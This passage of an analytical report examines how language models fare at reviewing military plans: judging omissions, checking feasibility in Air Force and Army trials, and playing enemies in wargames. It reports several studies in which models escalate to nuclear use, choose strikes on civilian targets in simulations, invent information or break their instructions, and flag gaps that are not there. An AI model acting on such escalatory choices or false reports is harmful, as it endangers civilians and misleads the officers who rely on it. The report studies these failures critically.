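Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells Thunderforge and Donovan. The company's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) argues that the future of military AI lies in networks of agents, not in larger models alone. Poor results for single models working from a single prompt suit that argument. However, the study's packets, checklists, briefs and individual verdicts are public, so outsiders can check the work. No independent replication appears to exist yet.

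### Marking with the answers in hand

The models wrote the briefs from twelve headings and a set of documents. The judge had a much easier task because each item came with the correct answer and the conditions for passing. For the table of partners, the item listed the governments the brief had to name, so the judge only had to look for them.

To test the judge, four planners with joint military education credentials marked 190 item verdicts, using the same information the judge had. They split evenly on 26. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78 per cent of the time.

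Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The planners failed 66 per cent of the items and the judge failed 57 per cent, so if both had marked at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 52 per cent. Their actual agreement was 26 percentage points higher, out of a possible 48. This ratio, 0.54, is called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the four planners, kappa was only 0.42. Competent officers often disagree about whether a brief has made a point, even with the answer in front of them, which limits how well any reviewer can score against them.

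The kind of mistakes the judge made matters more to a staff, and this can be worked out from the published percentages. In 122 of the verdicts, the question was whether the brief contained something it should. The planners' majority found 73 things missing. The judge reported 71, and 61 of these were on the planners' list. So about six in seven of its reports were right, and it overlooked about one omission in six, which is good enough to be useful.

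The judge did much worse on wrong moves. On the other 42 verdicts, the planners found seven wrong moves and the judge found 19, including six of the planners' seven. Some of these items were worded so that a pass could mean the brief had made the mistake. The researchers corrected 13 such items before the main grading, so the problem may be smaller now. But their headline count of three to five wrong moves per brief comes from the same judge, and it deserves less confidence than the figures on omissions.

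The researchers also picked this judge and its instructions because they agreed best with these planners, which inflates the result somewhat. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the planners on 73 per cent of the items and Claude Opus 5 on 65 per cent. Claude Opus 5 had written better briefs than either version of GPT-5.6, so a headquarters can't assume the model that writes the best analysis will also be the best reviewer.

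### Reviewing without a list

Officers are more likely to hand a model a draft and ask what is missing. No published test of this seems to have used a finished military plan with known gaps. The closest parallel is in medicine, where software drafts notes from recorded consultations and a second model checks each note against the transcript.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was complete and the other had a single planted error. The error was either a missing fact, such as a drug allergy, or an added or altered statement. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Eight versions of the judge scored 79 to 94 per cent on added or altered statements and 50 to 63 per cent on omissions.

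Telling the judge to look for omissions did little except make it flag more notes. In the pass-or-fail versions, it then failed about 41 per cent of the notes with something missing, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones. These judges worked without intermediate reasoning. A model from another family did better, catching about 20 per cent of omissions with few false alarms.

A missing fact leaves no text for the model to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness in a simpler task, in which models were given the original document and had to identify what someone had deleted from it. Fewer deletions made the task harder. Marking each gap improved performance substantially, but nobody can mark the gaps in a real plan without already knowing where they are.

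*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues more generally that a reviewer who can judge with perfect accuracy whether any named item belongs on a list could remove every wrong entry without ever finding a missing one, because finding it requires thinking of candidates. Asking reviewers to suggest candidates creates a different problem, because they can suggest wrong ones. In the paper's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters suggested more than five wrong additions per item.

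Models also report gaps that aren't there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, includes 37 examples of the AI reviewer calling something missing that was in the reviewed paper, sometimes in another section or in the supplementary material. The study's explanation is that the reviewer had to summarise material when it ran out of room, and lost details. A model reviewing a plan with a dozen annexes could easily make the same mistake. These examples don't show how often the error occurs, but an officer who is told that the plan has no medical evacuation should search the annexes before rewriting anything.

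### From an open question to a checklist

Fox and colleagues recovered part of the loss by changing the task. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked the note for each one. This caught 25 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the complete ones. Another version, which cost less to run, did everything in one request with more room for reasoning. It caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent. Fox works for Composo, which runs such judges commercially, but the results are modest enough that they hardly seem promotional. Doctors also missed most omissions in another study that the paper cites, catching between a quarter and a third when they reviewed AI-drafted messages.

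Both versions did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. A similar gap in a plan could go unnoticed if the summary states that casualties will receive care but the medical annex makes no provision for it. Each checklist entry should therefore specify where the staff expects to find the answer.

These studies support having language models review a plan against a checklist more than they support asking the models what is missing. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same military plan. MA-Bench gave a checklist to its judge and not to its writers, but writing a brief also differs from marking one in many other ways, so the judge's 78 per cent and the best writer's 62 per cent are not directly comparable.

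The value of a checklist depends on its entries. If an entry reads "The plan must deal with a shortage of 100 tonnes a day", MA-Bench suggests that a good model would usually notice if the plan failed to do so, but a staff able to write that entry has already found the flaw. Officers could write a more general entry in peacetime and use it for years, such as "Does the plan compare the daily requirement with the port's capacity?" The model must then find both figures and compare them itself, and the judge's 78 per cent does not show how well it would do that.

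A staff could use the method from the clinical study. A model would read the orders, intelligence and surveys before seeing the plan, and list everything any plan for this mission must address. Officers would remove the trivial entries and add judgements the documents don't contain, such as when the commander must decide on a second port. The model would then check the plan against each entry, quoting the relevant passage or reporting that it found none, and officers would investigate each reported gap.

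The officers' additions would matter most, because the models in MA-Bench were weakest on inferred judgements. But the judge agreed with the planners about equally well on stated facts, combined facts and inferred judgements, so once a person has put a judgement on the list, a model can probably check for it about as well as it checks for a port's capacity. For entries that a model lists by itself, the clinical result of a little over a third is the safer guide, and the clinical notes only had to repeat facts from a conversation.

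MA-Bench has an average of 126 items per crisis, each with an answer and a source, and a staff with a day to plan can't write a list that detailed. It could instead keep a shorter standing list of questions from doctrine and past operations and spend its time on the few that are specific to the mission. A plan can still pass every item and fail because of something nobody thought to list.

### Trials with officers

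The nearest thing to a comparison with human planners comes from the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), an instructor and a student describe how 14 students did mission analysis by hand while two others used AI agents on a Palantir platform. The 14 students took about five hours and the pair took two. The article rates the AI brief as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams.

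The authors assigned these ratings themselves, using the students' brief as the standard, so anything both teams overlooked counts as a match. The agents ran on models of the GPT-4.1 generation, well behind those in MA-Bench. The AI brief's lack of risk assessments is more informative than the percentages. The article traces it to gaps in the agents' instructions. This is an example of a missing checklist entry, and a plain question about risk would have exposed it.

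Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division describe in a Modern War Institute article how they tried something closer to critique during a training rotation in Louisiana. Their brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions about the staff's own plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early. He then took the questions to a meeting where the staff had to answer them. Such questions do little harm if they are irrelevant, and they leave the staff to decide whether the plan has a gap. The article does not include a count of the questions that led to a change.

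The same staff used AI to extract tasks from orders and to draft text, and caught wrong unit names, invented map references and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. MA-Bench's judge could have missed errors like these because it had no documents to compare them with. A checklist review would need a separate check of every name and number against the source.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College who had access to a language model used it most during mission analysis, and most eagerly outside their own specialities. An artillery officer acting as a supply planner found it attractive, while students working in their own field often found its output redundant. Chapa and Cantu recommend that teams prepare standard prompts for checking their own work and set fixed points in the process at which they must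 use them. A supply checklist would probably help the artillery officer more than it would help an experienced supply officer, but the artillery officer would also be less able to tell when the model had wrongly ticked an item.

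## Judging whether a plan can work

A plan can cover every item on a checklist and still need more fuel than the tankers hold, or send trucks somewhere they can't reach by dawn. Staffs are meant to catch such faults with the feasibility test. Two American trials seem to conflict on how far software can help. In the Air Force trial mentioned earlier, the best tool's options were workable about twice as often as people's. The following spring, an Army brigade chose not to let language models write options.

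### The Air Force's 97 per cent

The Air Force held the trial in Las Vegas in September 2025, as the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH 3. Six companies and one in-house team brought tools, and the human planners came from the American, Canadian and British forces. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. Each answer was a sequence of actions with routes, timing and supporting aircraft, and was far smaller than an operational plan.

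According to the official figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's. The tool took under a minute, while people took about 19. *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, explains that a viable plan is one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is close to the doctrinal test of feasibility. The figures are rough. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said it saved up to 90 per cent of the time, but going from 19 minutes to under one would save about 95 per cent. Neither account explains who judged the options or how many there were.

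The comparison is biased towards the software because it sets the best of several tools against human planners in general. The Air Force appears not to have published scores for the other tools or for the best human team. A headquarters that buys one tool might not get the one that scored 97 per cent.

Ohlund acknowledged other problems in an interview with Breaking Defense. His team deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot some of it or remembered it wrongly. The winning software had the same pages, but its vendor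 had cleaned them up beforehand.

The result still has some value despite these conditions. Tired officers also face unfamiliar problems in war, and a program that keeps every figure available has a real advantage over people who have read a spreadsheet once. But the trial is much weaker evidence about an experienced supply staff with several days to work on its own speciality.

A viability rate is also a poor guide to whether the option a commander chooses can work. Suppose each option's viability is independent of the others'. If a tool with a 97 per cent rate offers ten options, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one can't work. If a human team with a 48 per cent rate offers three, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one can. In both cases someone still has to tell the good options from the bad, and the published results don't cover how well anyone did that.

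The participants' own assessments were more modest than the headline figure. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. But he told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that producing options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

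### An infrared weapon in cloud

DASH 2, two months earlier, had the narrower task of choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. This is targeting, not advice on a plan, but the mistakes were about feasibility. Major General Robert Claude described them in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the algorithm's options would not have worked. In his example, the software chooses a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

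The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was on par with people in accuracy. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so one fault accounted for at least two-thirds of the bad recommendations. Developers can easily fix such a fault once they find it, but until then the tool repeats it at great speed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If only 70 per cent were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and no officer could read them all to find the invalid ones.

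Breaking Defense contrasts DASH 3 with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. It doesn't name the tests, but DASH 2 may be one of them. The software matched people in July and did twice as well as them in September. Better tools may explain some of this, but the people also faced much less familiar problems in September. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore little evidence that the tools had begun to allow for cloud on their own.

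### A brigade that planned at the map

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning after the April 2026 training rotation in Louisiana, where its executive officer had AI write questions about the staff's plan. The brigade had spent a year building AI into its planning, and each staff section had its own bots supplied with doctrine. But its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, chose not to use them to develop courses of action. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*.

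The plans officer worked out the concept at a map with the commander and the operations officer. He then described it aloud for twenty minutes while software transcribed him, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order in the correct format. The Modern War Institute article, written by three of Bell's officers, puts the time for each full brigade order at roughly 23 hours. The brigade also quickly issued warning orders, which tell subordinate units what is coming so that they can start preparing. These went out less than half an hour after the division's order arrived by Bell's account, and within an hour according to the article. Bell also reports that the battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early and used the time to rehearse and add obstacles, though no similar brigade did the same exercise without AI for comparison.

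Neither Bell nor his officers describe a trial in which a model wrote courses of action and did badly. The officers mostly argued that choosing where to mass forces and how much risk to accept is the commander's job. Bell's own phrase, "did not want to use it", is weaker than the article's headline. Still, the wrong travel times his officers caught are the kind of mistake we would expect if his explanation is right. A column moving at 20 kilometres an hour takes three hours to cover a 60-kilometre road. If a model used the straight-line distance of 40 kilometres, its estimate would be an hour too short. The officers don't say what caused the errors, but ordinary route-planning software with a good map would do this calculation correctly.

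Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) reached a less absolute conclusion in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*. They adapted a Palantir platform to write courses of action for a battalion and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had drafted. It showed promise on some of them but also misinterpreted data and gave inconsistent answers. They considered the lack of robust graphics its worst weakness, a serious gap because so much of a tactical plan is on the map.

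Bell was happier to have AI criticise a plan. His staff used it to find weaknesses in the courses of action they had written, according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026). But if he is right about three-dimensional space, a model will also be weak at criticising any part of a plan that depends on terrain. For example, it will miss that a ridge blocks the guns' view of the road if it can't locate the ridge.

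### COA-GPT

Army researchers have spent more than four years on a tool for the job that Bell ruled out. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe an early version in *COA-GPT*. They gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant, along with short extracts from doctrine on attack and defence. A user then supplied the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and map coordinates.

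The model wrote courses of action, each with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. A command could send the unit to a point, fighting any enemies it met on the way, or order it to attack a particular enemy. The system drew the plan on a map, the user typed corrections, and the model revised it. Once the user approved the plan, the system simulated it and counted the losses on both sides.

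The instructions also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible. The explanation is only more text from the same model, so it can't count as a check. The simulation did check the plans, but it ran after approval, and its results did not go back to the model for another attempt.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system on a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges and destroy 17 enemy units that mostly held fixed positions. Each variant of the system wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Even without human corrections, the text version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With two rounds of corrections, the best variant came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert.

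Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old. They were a weak test of feasibility even at the time. The model received no information about fuel, ammunition or supply. Each plan was run ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs are closer to five independent results. The corrections were two fixed sentences that the researchers had written, and they revealed much of a good solution, such as splitting the force to attack both enemy artillery units.

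The plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each unit got a single command at the start, whereas the human expert could direct units throughout. The scores may not fully reflect these losses. A unit earned 10 points for crossing a bridge and 10 for destroying an enemy, and losing the unit subtracted 10. A unit that did both and was then destroyed still added a net 10 points, which a commander might not consider a good trade.

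One comparison bears on Bell's complaint. Before any corrections, the variants that also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it did no better than the older methods. The variant that received only text and coordinates, for which someone had already converted the terrain into numbers, did better than the older methods.

The tool appeared again in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. In the new version, leaders can show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory published it five days before the experiment ended, and it contains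 no results.

### Cause and effect

Many plans fail through a chain of events. A crane breaks, the fuel arrives a day late, the trucks stop, and two days later the guns run out of shells. A planner who checks each annex separately may miss the connection.

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*. They removed names, dates and places from ten battle scenarios, then gave the scenarios to three language models from 2025 and to officers ranging from new graduates to senior commanders. The models had to assess both sides, propose opening moves, adapt to surprises such as a supply failure, and trace the causes of the outcome. The researchers conclude that models can give officers valuable support but that AI-led command is premature.

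Even that first point has weaker support than it seems to, because of their method. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers analysed the fifth answer because it was the most complete and coherent. An officer who asks once can't count on getting the best of five. The scenarios came from material for miniature wargames, and although the paper calls them historical, some never happened, including a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977. The paper describes comparing answers with actual events, but answers about that battle could only be compared with what the scenario's author imagined. The models' failure to recognise an invented battle is also poor evidence that removing the names prevented recognition.

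### Pairing a model with a checker

For physical chains like the one that starts with the crane, planners don't have to rely on a model's reasoning, because other software can calculate the result. In 2024, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general version of this approach, called LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models can't reliably produce correct plans or check their own work, but are good at suggesting candidate plans. A separate program should test each candidate and report any errors, and the model should try again until a candidate passes. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a separate check is still worthwhile even if a model is wrong only once in 33 attempts, as the winning tool in DASH 3 was.

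The checker might be a simulation or a solver, which is a program that looks for a solution to a set of constraints and can sometimes prove that there is none. In the port plan, the force needs 600 tonnes a day for ten days, but the port can unload only 500 tonnes a day. Suppose the staff has also recorded that the fishing harbour can open after two days of work and then handle up to 150 tonnes a day.

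| Round | The model's proposal | The checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring everything through the port. | Fails: 100 tonnes short every day, 1,000 in all. |
| 2 | Also land 100 tonnes a day at the fishing harbour. | Fails: the harbour is closed on days 1 and 2, so the force ends 200 tonnes short. |
| 3 | Land 125 tonnes a day there once it opens. | Fails: the total reaches 6,000 tonnes, but the force is 200 short after day 2 and catches up only on day 10. |
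| 4 | Land 100 tonnes a day there once it opens, and fly in 100 tonnes on each of the first two days. | Passes, provided the aircraft are on the list of available forces. |

The third proposal has the correct total, so an officer in a hurry might approve it, and a checker that tested only the total would approve it too. The checker in this example rejects it only because someone specified that the force must have 600 tonnes every day. If there were no aircraft, a solver could also prove that no schedule would meet the need on day 1. The staff would then know to stop looking for a better schedule and ask the commander to delay the operation or use a smaller force.

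The fourth plan has no slack, so a simulation is useful here. Suppose each day has a 95 per cent chance that everything arrives in full, independent of the other days. The chance of ten full days in a row is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. A plan that passed every constraint would therefore leave the force short at some point in about four cases out of ten. With a daily chance of 99 per cent, the plan would succeed about nine times in ten, so it would be useful for the staff to spend an afternoon checking the crane maintenance records. Even then, a storm that closes both harbours for three days would break the assumption that the days are independent.

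### What a checker can and cannot verify

A checker can confirm the arithmetic errors and contradictions that an officer could verify at a desk. It can also answer harder questions of quantity, such as whether a convoy can arrive in time or on which day a shortage will begin, and compare two alternatives using the same figures. With good terrain data, mapping software can verify distances, slopes and lines of sight, so Bell's objection is partly an argument for connecting a model to such software.

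A constraint checker can't detect that the engineering survey was wrong or that the harbour's owner will refuse consent, and it is no better than a wargame for estimating how likely the enemy is to lay mines. The commander still has to decide whether a 40 per cent risk of a shortage is acceptable. The checker also misses anything that nobody turned into a constraint, including omissions of the kind that MA-Bench found. For example, a plan with no field hospital would pass if nobody had listed casualties.

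The model can also make mistakes when entering data into the checker. If it enters the port's capacity as 600 tonnes, the first proposal passes, and the staff receives a wrong answer supported by a calculation. Officers should therefore compare the table of inputs with the original documents. For the port plan, this means checking a handful of numbers, which takes much less time than checking the model's prose.

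A model can be connected to a simulation without getting any of these benefits. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to protect a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units. In half of the sessions, the participants had an assistant made of three language models. The first wrote an overall plan, the second suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and the third answered questions. The simulation sent the models updates on events but did not test their suggestions before a participant saw them.

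The suggestions were credible, but participants handled threats no better or faster than without the assistant. They used it fairly little, and it distracted them most when they were busiest. The models sometimes produced false information or broke rules in their instructions, and Price and colleagues recommend adding checks on the output. All ten participants worked for CAE, the company that makes the simulation, and none had military experience. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The assistant was also tested during fast-moving events, when people have much less time to read than a staff does during planning.

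### Reading the trials together

The Air Force's and the brigade's results conflict less than they appear to. The winning tool in DASH 3 had a closed problem, and its developers had already cleaned up a spreadsheet that gave the performance of every missile and jammer. The brigade had to defend real ground against a live opponent, and much of what mattered about that ground was not in any table. The published accounts also don't specify whether the winning tool used a language model. If it relied mainly on conventional calculation, its 97 per cent is not evidence for or against what Bell said about language models.

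The two trials are consistent with the rule that software can be trusted more to judge feasibility when people have already put the problem into numbers and another program can check the answer. A language model working from an order and a map image has neither advantage, so its travel times and supply totals need the same checking as a person's.

About half of the human planners' options in DASH 3 would not have worked, which suggests that a machine critic would have many flawed plans to catch under those conditions. The Air Force could run the tools on those same options and count how many bad ones they flag and how many good ones they wrongly reject. It has already judged the options itself, so it could check the tools' answers against its own, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

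## Predicting how an opponent will react

The final schedule for the invented port plan gave the force 600 tonnes a day if nobody interfered. The enemy could mine the channel, fire missiles at the cranes, threaten the owner of the fishing harbour, or do nothing. Each attack would expose a different weakness, and minesweepers would not protect the cranes from missiles. A criticism such as "the plan depends on one port" therefore contains a forecast, usually unstated, that the enemy will notice the port and be able and willing to attack it.

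The forecast may also have to extend several moves ahead, because an enemy that sees minesweepers may attack the cranes instead. Several institutions have tried using a language model to play the enemy in a wargame.

### What it takes to play the enemy

A convincing portrayal of an enemy must include its aims, because a government that wants better terms in a negotiation will take different risks from one that fears for its survival. The enemy's doctrine and equipment limit its methods. Its leaders may fear humiliation more than losses, and rival ministries, a restless public or a fuel shortage may stop them from doing what they want.

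The enemy also acts on what it believes, which may be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022) argues that AI should help players understand adversaries who have uncertainties and misimpressions of their own. An officer can easily make the mistake of pasting the whole plan into a language model and asking how the enemy would respond. The simulated enemy then knows the plan and can attack the port on the worst possible day, although the real enemy may not know which port the force will use.

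A simulated response is plausible if people who know the opponent think it might respond that way, and accurate if it matches what the opponent would actually do. Predicted likelihoods should also be accurate. If a model gives each of many reactions a 20 per cent chance, about one in five should happen. Experts can judge plausibility by reading the response, but to judge accuracy they need to compare predictions with real events.

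### An AI Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had a model play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model as an off-the-shelf "ChatGPT 4.0", which was already a generation old. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. On each of five turns, the model had to weigh Russian priorities, the interests of bodies such as the defence ministry, and a penalty for escalation.

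When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic. The NATO players split over whether to press on or hold back, which helps a critic see where an allied plan might fail.

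The specialists also found this Russia too rational. It escalated in small steps and never made a direct nuclear threat, and its ministries and forces worked together without the breakdowns and distorted reports that the specialists expect of the real ones. Wolfe suggests this happened because the escalation penalty rewarded caution and because general-purpose models tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers. One game with one prompt can't separate these two causes. The prompt also gave Putin's regime the greatest weight without describing how Putin makes decisions, and it left out Russian military intelligence, so the institute was responsible for some of the missing volatility.

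The model also made factual mistakes. It cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. A gamemaster was checking the output for obvious errors at the time.

NATO's own wargamers ran a more basic test that month, called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that AI played a complete game by itself and produced a coherent story, but with critical procedural failures. In a later phase, where AI helped human players, it followed the rules much better once the designers had put them into a structured format. The centre names no model and gives no figures. An AI opponent that breaks the rules is of little use, but following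 them is a lower standard than playing like a particular enemy.

### From caution to escalation

Earlier experiments had raised the opposite worry, that models were too aggressive. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had models run invented nations in simulated crises. Most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

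*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China with two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or asked only for the team's decision. The simulations could not reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which suggests that a model may do poorly at playing a particular admiral or president. Both studies used models of the GPT-4 generation, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

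*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the method of Rivera and colleagues to study strikes on civilians. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented nations for 14 turns, and each nation chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each ran 30 simulations. At least one nation attacked a purely civilian target in 16.7 per cent of Gemini-2.5's simulations, about a third of GPT-4o's and 66.7 per cent of LLaMA-3.1's. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

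These breach rates look less extreme when compared with the number of actions taken. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions. Five of the 30 options were civilian strikes, so choosing 252 actions at random would have produced about 42. Half of the options were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. Still, a planner should worry about any adviser that sometimes proposes bombing a hospital. The same choice may be realistic in a simulated enemy, because some real enemies do bomb hospitals. Training a model never to propose it will make the model a safer adviser but a less accurate simulation of such an enemy.

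### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most detailed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved simultaneously, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

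The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself, in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

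Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The list included eight concessions of varying size, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

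GPT-5.2 looked much more restrained in a larger study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games that long, still far below GPT-5.2's 64 per cent. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games, which gave the models a hostile opponent, often a deadline, and leaders with assigned personalities. Payne told the players that one leader was unpredictable,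 so Gemini's "madman" style was partly the role it had been given. In the Arctic game, which penalised escalation, Russia was cautious.

It is hard to tell whether newer models behave differently from older ones as opponents, because these studies did not run the same game on models from 2023 and 2026. None of the studies tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which took the mission-analysis test described earlier. The instability that Rivera and colleagues found has not gone away. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

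### Forecasts that failed at the deadline

Payne's models also had to predict each other's moves, which is closer to a critic's job than choosing their own. On a scale where all-out war is 1,000, their average error in games without deadlines was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Payne calls this generally accurate. A forecaster who always predicted that the opponent would repeat its last move might have done nearly as well, so that would be the baseline to beat.

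The prediction errors that led to defeat came in games with deadlines. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic strikes and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced. Gemini considered whether GPT-5.2 would now cross the nuclear threshold, but predicted that it would mobilise its conventional forces instead. GPT-5.2 launched a broad nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war, and Gemini lost.

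Both losers had considered the danger but judged a milder response more likely. A planner could have benefited from their list of possible responses but been badly misled by their choice of the most likely one. But the opponents in these games were other language models, so the results don't show how well a model would predict how a human government would react.

### The case for AI opponents

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) review 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They argue that language models are rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning and will one day surpass them, and they call for more research on safety.

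A model that plans better than the enemy's staff will not necessarily predict accurately what that staff will do. It will find moves the staff would miss and avoid mistakes the staff would make, so a plan that would have exploited those mistakes will look worse than it is. The reply *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) goes further, arguing that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide data about models. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, far less has been written on retreat or ending a war, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This would fit Payne's games, in which the models did not use the concessions available to them, though Panda and Reddie admit that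 it is hard to trace a model's behaviour to its sources.

A more practical argument for AI opponents is that the best human players are overbooked and expensive to bring together, as CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out. For many plans, the alternative to a simulated Russia is a busy officer playing the Russian side, who may also be wrong about Russia.

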